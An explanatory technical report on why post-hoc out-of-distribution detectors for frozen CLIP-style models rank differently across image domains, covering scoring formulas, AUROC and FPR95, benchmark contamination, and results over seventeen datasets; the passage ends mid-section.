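# Why out-of-distribution detectors for vision-language models fail in new domains, and how benchmark rankings mislead

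## How a frozen image-text model is used to flag unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the categories a machine-learning system has to deal with. An image classifier with a list of two hundred bird species will assign one of them to any picture, even a boat or a blank frame. A detector gives each image a score that reflects how familiar it looks. If the score falls below a threshold, the system refuses the image or passes it to a person. The need for detection is clearest where a confident wrong answer does damage, as in medical diagnosis or driving.

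Older detectors usually relied on a classifier trained for the task. Vision-language models removed that step. With CLIP, the best known, which OpenAI released in 2021, a user types in the names of the classes and the pretrained model sorts images into them without further training. Researchers call such a model frozen, and they call a rule that scores its outputs to flag unfamiliar images a post-hoc detector. Many such rules exist, and users tend to choose whichever ranks highest on published tests, most of which are based on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Two preprints from the summer of 2026 examined this practice. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found that the ranking of the detectors changes with the kind of image. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, found that detectors ranked near the top on photographs did worse than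 guessing on images of stained tissue.

### One space for pictures and words

CLIP is a pair of neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the widely used ViT-B/16 version, 768 in the larger ViT-L/14). The training, which Ming, Cai and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, summarise, used 400 million images with their captions. Its objective pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Closeness here means cosine similarity,

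$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

To sort images into classes, the user puts each class name into a template such as "this is a photo of a dog", encodes the phrases once, and assigns each image to the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CLIP a matching image and text typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.3, and a mismatched pair around 0.1. Most detectors for such models work by amplifying and combining these small differences.

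Researchers choose the template's wording as part of the set-up. De la Jara and colleagues used "a photo of a" for every dataset, even for satellite tiles and drawings. Wisell and Sekeh wrote five histology templates for their tissue images and spelled out the dataset's abbreviations, changing STR to "cancer-associated stroma".

This procedure has no option for "none of these". In an example from Ming and colleagues, the model labels a tree as a bird because the user's list includes birds but not trees.

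### What counts as unfamiliar

Before CLIP, researchers mostly took out-of-distribution to mean "drawn from a different distribution than the training data". That definition is of little use for a model whose training data cover much of what people photograph and write about. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), therefore defines the task by the classes the user names. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of those classes and out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, if it belongs to none of them, whether or not CLIP's pretraining data included such images. A photograph of a wolf is ID for a user whose list includes wolves and OOD for a user who listed only dog breeds, even though the model and its vectors are identical.

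Researchers call a change of class a semantic shift and a change in appearance within the same class a covariate shift. If the user has named "dog", a pencil sketch of a dog is still ID. The survey by Miyai and colleagues describes "full-spectrum" tests that count blurred, redrawn or newly collected pictures of the named classes as ID, so rejecting them lowers a detector's score. Cosine scores don't separate the two shifts cleanly, because a low cosine between a sketch and the phrase "a photo of a dog" can come from the drawing style as well as from the absence of a dog.

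Here, a domain is a kind of image, such as everyday photographs, satellite tiles or stained tissue. When a detector is moved to a new domain, the user generally supplies a new list of classes, and the ID images are now, for example, tiles or tissue. These images are unusual compared with CLIP's training images, but the user wants the detector to accept them.

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the named classes. If the classes include dogs, for example, a wolf is a near outlier and a close-up of woven cloth is a far outlier.

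### Seven scores

Here $v$ is the vector of an image, and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are its cosines with the $K$ class names. For every score below, a higher value means a more familiar image. Wisell and Sekeh define theirs so that a higher value means a less familiar image, which doesn't affect the results.

MaxLogit is the simplest: the cosine of the best-matching class name and nothing else,

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}=\max_k c_k .$$

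Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed, first passes the cosines through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The score is the largest share:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}=\max_k \frac{e^{c_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{c_j/T}},\qquad T=1.$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how far the softmax exaggerates differences. The argument for using the softmax is that an outlier's cosines with the class names tend to be similar, while an ID image's best cosine rises further above the average. With many classes, the best cosines of ID images and outliers overlap heavily, and comparing each image's best cosine with the rest separates the two groups somewhat better. Ming and colleagues also prove that, above a certain temperature, using the softmax score accepts no more outliers than using the best cosine alone, provided that every outlier's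 second-best cosine exceeds the average over all classes but the best by less than some small amount. They checked the temperature condition on 100 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants and animals as outliers, and found a lower bound of about 0.65, below their setting of 1. However, the proof also relies on the assumption about outliers' cosines, and one pair of photographic datasets cannot establish that it holds for other kinds of image.

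Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the same formula but with the small temperature built into the encoder, which started at 0.07 in CLIP's training. At a small temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the two best-matching classes, while at a temperature of 1 all the classes affect it about equally.

Energy adds up the evidence over all classes:

$$S_{\text{Energy}}=\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c_k/\tau}.$$

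An image gets a high value if it matches one name very well or many names fairly well, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much one strong match counts relative to many weaker ones. De la Jara and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, while Wisell and Sekeh's formula uses the encoder's own temperature.

Suppose there are three classes, and one image has cosines of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 while another has 0.10 for every class. MaxLogit is 0.30 for the first image and 0.10 for the second, MCM is 0.379 and 0.333, MSP at a temperature of 0.07 is 0.90 and 0.33, and Energy at a temperature of 1 is 1.27 and 1.20. All four scores rank the first image as more familiar, but they can disagree on other images. An image with cosines of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 scores higher than one with 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 on MaxLogit but lower on MCM, because MaxLogit measures the level of the best match, while MCM measures its sharpness,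 meaning its margin over the average match.

Mahalanobis distance leaves the class names out of the score and works with images alone. The user collects ID images, computes the mean vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around those means, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}=-\min_k\,(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k).$$

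The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If ID images have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. The hard part is estimating $\Sigma$, which has 131,328 separate entries for 512-dimensional vectors. Ming and colleagues warn that its inverse becomes inaccurate when images are scarce. Wisell and Sekeh stabilize the estimate by blending it with a matrix that assumes equal spread in all directions. The class means also require labels. Wisell and Sekeh use true labels where available, while de la Jara and colleagues use CLIP to predict them by assigning each unlabelled ID image to its best-matching class name.

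GL-MCM, short for global and local maximum concept matching, adds parts of the image to the whole. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, start from the fact that photographs rarely hold a single object. ImageNet's pictures of stretchers mostly include people, for instance. CLIP forms its vector for the whole image as a weighted average over regions, and the weights take no account of which objects the user has named, so that a person in the frame dilutes the stretcher. The remedy is to skip the averaging and compare each region with the class names separately. In ViT-B/16 the regions form a grid of 14 by 14, which makes 196 patches. With $c_{i,k}$ for the cosine between patch $i$ and class $k$, the score is

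$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}=S_{\text{MCM}}+\lambda\,\max_{i,k}\frac{e^{c_{i,k}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_{i,j}/T}}.$$

One patch that clearly shows a named object is enough to raise the total. The user sets the weight $\lambda$. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the image, and 1.0 for two datasets of busier scenes. A user who wants to reject images in which the named object is only a detail would lower $\lambda$.

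NegLabel brings in words from outside. Jiang and colleagues take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keep those far in meaning from the class names. For each candidate word they compute its distance (the negative cosine) from every class name and take the 5th percentile of those distances. That is close to the distance from the nearest class name, but a single odd name on the user's list cannot dictate it. The 10,000 words with the largest values become the negative labels. If $n_1,\dots,n_M$ are the cosines of the image with these words, the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the user's own classes:

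$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c_k/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}.$$

The numerator sums over all classes, so a husky image's score doesn't drop if it matches "malamute" equally well. Some of the 10,000 words will match an ID image by accident. To limit the effect, the method splits the words into groups, computes the score in each group and averages the scores.

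The theory behind NegLabel is a counting argument. Suppose each negative word matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other words. If we use 10,000 words and set these probabilities to 1% and 2% for illustration, an ID image collects about 100 matches and an outlier about 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14. Adding more words separates the two groups further. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to words with unequal probabilities, but it starts from the assumption that $p_2$ is higher than $p_1$. If the ID images in some domain matched the words more often than the outliers did, the same arithmetic would separate the groups in the wrong order.

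| Detector | What the score reads | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | Best class cosine | Class names |
| MCM | Largest softmax share, temperature 1 | Class names |
| MSP | Largest softmax share, encoder's temperature | Class names |
| Energy | Soft total over all class cosines | Class names |
| GL-MCM | MCM plus the best single patch | Class names and access to patch vectors |
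| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class mean | ID images, with true or guessed labels |
| NegLabel | Share of the user's classes against outside words | Class names and a large word list |

De la Jara and colleagues describe seven detectors as zero-shot, but one of them, Mahalanobis, does not meet the definition in the survey by Miyai and colleagues, which allows no ID images at any stage. (De la Jara and colleagues do report it as a separate tier of resources.) The names MSP and Energy each refer to two different versions of a score. Both scores come from older work on trained classifiers, and Ming and colleagues ran them in that form, on a linear layer trained with labelled ID images on top of CLIP's vectors. The supplement by Wisell and Sekeh contains both versions: one passage computes MSP and Energy from such a trained layer, and another defines them by the class-name cosines.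 Rows labelled "Energy" in two tables may therefore have needed different data or computed different quantities.

### Grading a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn ID image has a higher score than a randomly drawn outlier, with ties counting half. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Suppose three ID images score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and three outliers score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The ID image scores higher in two of the nine ID-outlier pairs (0.4 over 0.3 and 0.5 over 0.3), so the AUROC is 2/9, or 22%.

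AUROC doesn't use a threshold, but a working system needs one. Ming and colleagues follow the common practice of choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%, because they accept outliers and ID images at the same rate. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of the three ID images means accepting all three, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. Every outlier then passes, so the FPR95 is 100%.

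A detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly on FPR95. If it scores 90% of ID images above every outlier and the other 10% below every outlier, its AUROC is 90%. But accepting 95% of ID images requires a threshold low enough to include some of that 10%, which also lets in every outlier, so its FPR95 is 100%. The results differ because FPR95 depends on the ID images that look least familiar to the detector, whereas AUROC averages over all ID images.

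Published FPR95 figures can also be slightly optimistic, since researchers may set the threshold on the test's own ID images. De la Jara and colleagues do this for their benchmark figures, but set the deployment threshold on a separate set of ID images, because a user in the field would not have the test images.

### When a score points the wrong way

A score unrelated to the classes would have an AUROC near 50%, so a score with an AUROC of 22% is separating the two groups fairly well but putting them in the wrong order. Changing the score's sign reverses the order of every pair and raises the AUROC to 7/9, or 78%. This report calls an AUROC clearly below 50% an inversion. Results slightly below 50% don't count because they can arise by chance. In Wisell and Sekeh's tests, which compare 250 ID images with 250 outliers, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about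 2.6 points, so a result of 48% is compatible with guessing but 30% is not.

Reversing the score helps only if the score is inverted, and a user cannot tell from ID images alone whether it is. A user with the three ID scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 can compute their average, their spread and a threshold, but these are the same whether the outliers will score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Reversing the score raises the AUROC from 22% to 78% for the first set of outliers and lowers it from 100% to zero for the second.

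Unlabelled images from the field help only a little. Their scores might form two clusters, but the user can't tell which one holds the outliers without already knowing something else, such as that outliers are rare. A detector could also flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. In the example, this would catch the outliers at 0.6 and 0.7 without any labels, but it would also reject ID images that match their class name exceptionally well. All seven detectors instead apply a single threshold and treat images with higher scores as more familiar.

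A sample from the new domain with its outliers labeled shows whether a score is inverted there. The result applies only to the outliers in the sample, because a score may be inverted for one kind of outlier and sound for another. Wisell and Sekeh, whose method relies on such a sample, cautiously give a weight of zero to any detector that scores 50% or less on it, instead of reversing the detector.

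## ImageNet: where the rankings come from and what its test sets hide

Early work on out-of-distribution detection mostly used small, blurry pictures such as those in CIFAR, a pair of datasets with 10 and 100 everyday classes. According to Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang and Li argued in 2021 that methods tuned on such pictures may not carry over to larger problems. In response, Huang and Li built the test on which most rankings are now based. It takes its ID images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and its outliers from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces). Researchers measure a detector's FPR95 or AUROC against each collection and average the four results.

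### The early case for expecting transfer

Ming and colleagues brought the four-set test to CLIP in 2022. They also claimed that one pretrained model could serve many tasks, because MCM needs only a new list of class names for each. To support this, they ran MCM with eight lists of ID classes, always against the same four outlier collections. The average FPR95 was 0.1% for car models, 1.7% for cat and dog breeds, 1.9% for dishes of food and 7.1% for bird species. With subsets of 10, 20 and 100 ImageNet classes it was 0.3%, 2.6% and 32.6%, and with all 1,000 it was 42.7%.

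These are good results for a method that needs no training, and they show some transfer. But every ID dataset consists of ordinary photographs, and most of the short lists make the task easy, since few plants or landscapes resemble a car. Ming and colleagues did not test satellite tiles, drawings or medical images.

Adaloglou and colleagues added a second reason for optimism. They tested 25 pretrained image encoders, classifying ID images by their 20 nearest training images and detecting outliers by cosine similarity to the single nearest one. They used four pairings of ID and outlier data: ImageNet with ImageNet-O, ImageNet with NINCO, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. Among the CLIP models, a linear fit on classification accuracy explained more than 92% of the variation in detection AUROC in every pairing (R² > 0.92).

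This correlation was measured across encoders with a single detector, one that doesn't use class names. It therefore doesn't show that a better classifier brings better detection in general, and a user can't rely on it to choose between MCM and NegLabel. It also covers only everyday photographs. When Adaloglou and colleagues held the architecture at ViT-B and varied the pretraining, the encoders no longer ranked in the same order in every pairing.

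### Changing only the outliers

De la Jara and colleagues ran MCM and NegLabel on the four classic collections and then on OpenOOD v1.5, a suite from 2023. The suite keeps iNaturalist and Textures, drops SUN and Places, and adds a third far collection, OpenImage-O. It also adds two near collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. Both tests used the same encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) and ID classes. FPR95 rose from 42.7% to 60.0% for MCM and from 26.0% to 46.2% for NegLabel.

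Almost all of the increase for MCM comes from the near outliers. In a separate run, De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 for MCM of 31.9% on iNaturalist, 43.7% on OpenImage-O, 59.5% on Textures, 79.9% on NINCO and 88.7% on SSB-hard. The three far collections average 45.0%, close to the classic result, while the two near ones average 84.3%, not much better than the 95% expected from guessing. A benchmark average therefore depends largely on how many near outliers are included. A suite with four far collections and one near collection would have made the same detector look considerably better.

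NegLabel beats MCM on both suites, by 16.7 points on the classic one and 13.8 on the newer one. The new outliers therefore change these two detectors' scores but not which one a user would choose.

Scores can also vary with the pretrained weights, even on the same outliers. Adaloglou and colleagues reran MCM with OpenAI's official ViT-B weights and got an FPR95 of 52.2% on the iNaturalist plants, where Ming and colleagues had reported 30.9%. They attribute the difference to different pretrained weights. This 21.3-point difference is larger than the gap between MCM and NegLabel on the classic average, so a ranking compiled from different papers may reflect the weights as much as the detectors.

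### Outliers that show the named classes

An outlier collection is contaminated if some of its images show an object from the ID classes. A detector is right to accept such an image, but the test counts this as an error.

De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. Both copies are 600 by 480 pixels, saved with slightly different compression. Nearly 73% of the colour values are identical, and the rest differ imperceptibly. The photograph therefore serves as both an ID image and an outlier in the same test.

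To see whether the closeness went beyond hand-picked pairs, they ran a nearest-neighbour probe. They put half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 25 per class, in a gallery and held out the rest. For each held-out image, and for 5,000 images from each of the four classic collections, they computed the highest cosine similarity with any gallery image. The threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out ImageNet images also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposed outliers.

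De la Jara and colleagues warn that the probe does not estimate how common duplicates are, and they do not claim that the collections are impossible to tell apart. The previous section supports this caution, since MCM, with the same encoder, rejects more than half of the images from these four collections. The probe does show that, at this threshold, similarity to the nearest of 25 photographs per class is about as useful as guessing. "Far" describes the distance between the labels, and the images can still be quite similar.

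Measuring contamination requires people to inspect the images, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein did in 2023 for the work that produced NINCO. They drew 400 images from each of eleven popular outlier datasets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the remaining images included 383 from iNaturalist, 368 from OpenImage-O, 288 from Textures, 208 from SSB-hard and only 153 from Places. Adaloglou and colleagues cite similar overlap rates from the original work, 59.5% for Places and 25.6% for Textures, and left Places out of most of their tests because of the overlap.

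A detector can improve its result on Places by rejecting images that belong to the user's classes. If 59.5% of the Places images show a named object, a detector that treated those images like any other ID images would accept 95% of them, and its FPR95 could not fall below about 57%. Ming and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 44.7% for MCM with the ViT-B/16 encoder and 35.4% with the larger ViT-L/14. Even if every image MCM accepted with the larger encoder showed a named object, it must have rejected at least 40% of the images that show one. Many of these objects are probably small details of a scene, and a user might not mind losing those images.

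Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, each image checked by eye for ImageNet objects. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO, but it also includes SSB-hard, from which the inspectors removed 48% of the sample, and Textures, from which they removed 28%. De la Jara and colleagues chose the suite partly because they thought it avoided the known faults of the older test, which overstates the improvement.

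Cleaning can also change which detector comes first. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, using the eleven full datasets and their cleaned samples. The best detector's FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on average, and a different detector had the lowest FPR95 after cleaning on seven of the eleven datasets. Some of those changes may be noise, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each. The experiment also used a trained classifier rather than CLIP.

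### Harder tests from within one dataset

A second complaint, separate from contamination, is that the classic test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that nine CLIP-based methods all scored between 90.4% and 94.8% AUROC on far outliers, which they call saturation. Scores this close make the ranking fragile, but they don't mean the problem is solved, since NegLabel still accepts about a quarter of the classic outliers at the usual threshold.

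Noda and colleagues responded with a set of benchmarks called OOD-X. The first, ImageNet-X, draws both its ID classes and its outliers from ImageNet. The researchers grouped the 1,000 classes by their immediate parent in the WordNet hierarchy and split each group between ID and outliers, with 500 classes in each set. For example, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is an outlier. Because all the images come from one collection, a detector cannot rely on differences in how two collections were photographed.

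ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected, redrawn and corrupted images of the same classes to both the ID and outlier sets. Wilds-FS-X uses two field datasets instead of ImageNet. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures, 91 randomly chosen animal labels are ID, and 90 others plus the label "empty" are outliers. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, 31 types of building or land use are ID and 31 others are outliers.

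Five of the nine methods use no ID images. MCM, GL-MCM and NegLabel work as described earlier, EOE has a language model name plausible outlier classes, and CLIPN adds a learned "no" to the text side. The other four, CoOp, LoCoOp, NegPrompt and IDPrompt, learn the wording of their prompts from a few ID images. The table gives each method's AUROC in per cent, with the best result in each column in italics.

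| Method | Far outliers | Near outliers | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| GL-MCM | 92.1 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| NegLabel | *94.8* | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 | *78.7* | 53.7 |
| EOE | 93.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| CLIPN | 93.8 | *82.5* | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | *56.4* |
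| LoCoOp | 93.5 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | *81.0* | *75.1* | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| IDPrompt | 90.4 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 51.4 |

No method ranks first in every column. NegLabel is first on the far outliers but eighth of nine on ImageNet-X, while NegPrompt is first on ImageNet-X and last on the wildlife pictures. The FMoW column deserves less weight because all nine results are within seven points of random guessing and within about five of each other.

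The wildlife pictures also complicate the link between classification and detection that Adaloglou and colleagues found, because a change that helps a model classify the animals it should know can make it worse at detecting others. CoOp uses the same score as MCM but learns its prompts from 16 images per class. Learning the prompts raised classification accuracy from 7.6% to 40.8% on one part of the iWildCam test, but AUROC over the whole test fell from 76.4% to 71.4%.

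Fi-ImageNet-1k (Rozumnyi and colleagues, September 2026) takes its outliers from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class, either because the annotators saw no matching class or because they were uncertain. Two trained annotators reviewed these images using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of ImageNet classes that each image might be confused with. A third annotator joined them where they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could name what it showed and the name lay outside the 1,000 classes. One such image showed a Denison barb, a fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". This left 655 outliers from 522 classes. Of the other images, 962 did show an ImageNet class and 980 stayed ambiguous.

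The images are hard because people had already mistaken them for members of the classes. For each of eight vision-language models, the lowest FPR95 from any score that uses only the class names was between 71.8% and 87.0%. GL-MCM had the lowest FPR95 on four models, and entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads over the classes, had the lowest on the other four. By AUROC, entropy was best on five models, GL-MCM on two and GEN, another softmax-based score, on one. MCM was not best on any model by either measure, although Rozumnyi and colleagues computed it at a temperature of 0.01, which makes it closer to MSP than to the original MCM.

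The pattern is different for eight classifiers trained or adapted on ImageNet. Variants of Mahalanobis have the lowest FPR95 on six of them, and NAC and ViM each have the lowest on one. The lowest FPR95 overall is 64.4%. With 655 images, the standard error of a single FPR95 is up to two percentage points, and a two-point lead amounts to about 13 images. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the task is hard than that any particular detector is best.

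Extra words help more than the choice of formula. NegLabel with its usual WordNet words averages 74.6% over the eight vision-language models. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, such as similar breeds or instruments, the average fell to 58.6%. With the 522 correct names of the outliers, which no user would have, it fell to 13.8%. CLIP-like encoders can therefore separate most of these images when given the right words. The advantage of the generated words may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.4 also described the images for the annotators who named them.

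The ranking of the word lists changes with other outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on thirteen older datasets, keeping the same models and ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The WordNet list did best on five, including iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and a combination of both lists did best on the other eight. The generated words alone did best only on Fi-ImageNet-1k. On the iNaturalist plants they averaged 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for WordNet.

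### ImageNet remains on the ID side

Contamination and saturation are both problems with the outlier images. Careful inspection removes contamination, and using outliers closer to the named classes reduces saturation. Neither fix changes the ID images, so a cleaner and harder ImageNet test can still mislead someone whose images are not ImageNet photographs.

AUROC compares the scores $S$ of ID images from a distribution $P$ with the scores of outliers from another distribution $Q$. OpenOOD v1.5, NINCO, Fi-ImageNet-1k and the classic test use different choices of $Q$, but they all use ImageNet photographs for $P$ and the same 1,000 class names to compute $S$. Moving to satellite tiles or stained tissue changes $P$, the class names and usually $Q$. Testing on more outlier sets therefore still ranks detectors for only one $P$. FPR95 has the same limitation, because the ID images alone determine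 its threshold.

Ming and colleagues' results show how much the choice of ID dataset matters. Besides MCM, they ran MaxLogit, which takes the highest cosine similarity without a softmax, on six of their ID datasets. The outlier collections and the encoder stayed the same, so only the ID images and class names differ between the rows below (average FPR95, in per cent).

| ID classes | MCM | MaxLogit |
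|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| Dishes of food | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.33 | 2.22 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 2.60 | 13.93 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 42.74 | 69.08 |

MCM leads MaxLogit by 26 points on all of ImageNet, but on the cats and dogs MaxLogit makes about a twelfth as many errors as MCM. Ming and colleagues described the two scores as similar on the easy datasets, which is fair, since either would satisfy a user. Still, the order of the two scores had already changed between sets of photographs in 2022, and contaminated or saturated tests are not needed to explain the change. MCM's lead also grows with the number of ImageNet classes, and De la Jara and colleagues found the same trend in controlled subsets, so the ImageNet ranking partly reflects how many classes are used.

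OOD-X lets us compare ImageNet rankings with a ranking on field data from wildlife cameras. Noda and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, where 1 would mean an identical order, so adding drawings and corrupted pictures to both sides of the test barely changed the ranking. Between ImageNet-X and the wildlife pictures, the correlation calculated from their results is −0.43. The ImageNet-X ranking therefore gave no usable guidance for the wildlife cameras. The negative value is not evidence of a systematic reversal, because with nine methods anything between about −0.7 and 0.7 is compatible with no relation. A user who trusted ImageNet-X, the harder and more carefully built benchmark, would have chosen NegPrompt, the worst of the nine methods on the wildlife pictures, while a user who relied on the old far outliers would have chosen NegLabel, the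 best.

That lucky choice is only one example, and the wildlife test changes both the in-distribution images and the outliers. De la Jara and colleagues varied the in-distribution data across seventeen datasets, and the detectors' ranking reversed repeatedly.

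## Birds, satellite tiles and drawings: one ranking overturned across seventeen datasets

De la Jara and colleagues kept the outliers fixed and changed the ID images, whereas the usual test keeps the ImageNet photographs and collects new outliers. They ran seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, each with its own class names, and used the same frozen encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16), scoring code and image preprocessing throughout.

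Two of the datasets are versions of ImageNet, with 1,000 and 200 classes. Four others are photographs with different classes: bird species (CUB-200), dishes of food, pet breeds and the mixed objects of Caltech-101. The satellite tiles of EuroSAT, a set of texture close-ups and the scenes of Pascal VOC differ more from ImageNet. Five more come from DomainNet, which shows the same object classes as quick line drawings (Quickdraw), sketches, clip art, paintings and infographics. The remaining three, the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, have their own outlier collections. All the others use the five OpenOOD v1.5 collections as outliers.

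### The table

The figures below are FPR95 in per cent, from fixed draws of 2,400 ID images and 1,500 outliers. The last two columns give each detector's average and worst result over sixteen datasets. De la Jara and colleagues left the textures dataset out of both because some of the outliers came from the same collection.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | CUB-200 birds | EuroSAT | Quickdraw | Painting | Mean | Worst |
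|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 47 | 2 | 38 | 45 | 50 | 36.5 | 89 |
| GL-MCM | 51 | 47 | 88 | 96 | 83 | 52.4 | 96 |
| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 55.8 | 98 |
| MSP | 68 | 77 | 98 | 97 | 89 | 63.7 | 98 |
| MaxLogit | 75 | 2 | 61 | 40 | 99 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 34.9 | 96 |
| Energy | 97 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 99 | 68.1 | 100 |

The rows are ordered by ImageNet ranking. On the satellite tiles and the line drawings, Mahalanobis moves from sixth place to first and Energy from last to second, while MCM, third on ImageNet, shares last place with MSP. Sampling error with 1,500 outliers is a point or two, far too small to explain these differences. De la Jara and colleagues later repeated the test with every available image. They dropped the texture outliers for birds, satellite tiles and most other datasets, but kept them for ImageNet-1K. MCM still did better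 than MaxLogit on ImageNet (60.7% against 75.7%) but worse on birds (26.1% against 3.0%) and satellite tiles (99.6% against 57.2%).

The rank correlation between the ImageNet-1K and EuroSAT columns is −0.49. This figure was calculated from the table, giving tied detectors the average of their ranks; De la Jara and colleagues do not report it. With seven detectors, a correlation must exceed about 0.79 in either direction to be unlikely by chance, so −0.49 does not establish a systematic reversal. But it does mean that the ImageNet ranking was no help in choosing a detector for the satellite tiles.

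The same calculation for other datasets gives 0.96 between the two ImageNet versions, −0.19 between ImageNet-1K and birds, −0.63 between ImageNet-1K and Quickdraw, and 0.85 between ImageNet-1K and Painting. The value for EuroSAT and Quickdraw, which look very different, is also 0.96. Some datasets therefore share a detector ranking with ImageNet and others share a quite different one, so the ranking doesn't vary at random from one dataset to the next.

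Mahalanobis has the best mean over the sixteen datasets, 34.9%, but it is useless on ImageNet, where it has its worst result, 96%. Someone choosing a detector by its ImageNet ranking would therefore have discarded Mahalanobis, while someone looking only at the mean would have missed its failure there. NegLabel has the lowest worst case, 89%, which is still close to the 95% expected from guessing. Both detectors also needed extra material, ID images for Mahalanobis and outside words for NegLabel.

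The averages are somewhat suspect because they depend on which datasets the researchers included. Five of the sixteen are DomainNet styles, and counting them as one dataset widens Mahalanobis's lead over NegLabel from 1.6 points to 4.8. Picking the best detector for each dataset would give an average of 22.1%, which is 12.8 points lower than using Mahalanobis everywhere, but it would require labelled outliers from each domain.

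### What the softmax removes

De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to the difference between level, which MaxLogit measures, and sharpness, which is how far the best cosine exceeds the average. MCM's formula implies that its score depends only on sharpness.

Suppose every cosine of an image rises by the same amount $\gamma$. The softmax share of class $k$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{(c_k+\gamma)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+\gamma)/T}}=\frac{e^{\gamma/T}\,e^{c_k/T}}{e^{\gamma/T}\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}=\frac{e^{c_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}} .$$

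The factor $e^{\gamma/T}$ cancels, so raising an image's similarity to every name by the same amount, such as 0.1, doesn't change its MCM score. This holds at any temperature, so it also applies to MSP and to both parts of GL-MCM.

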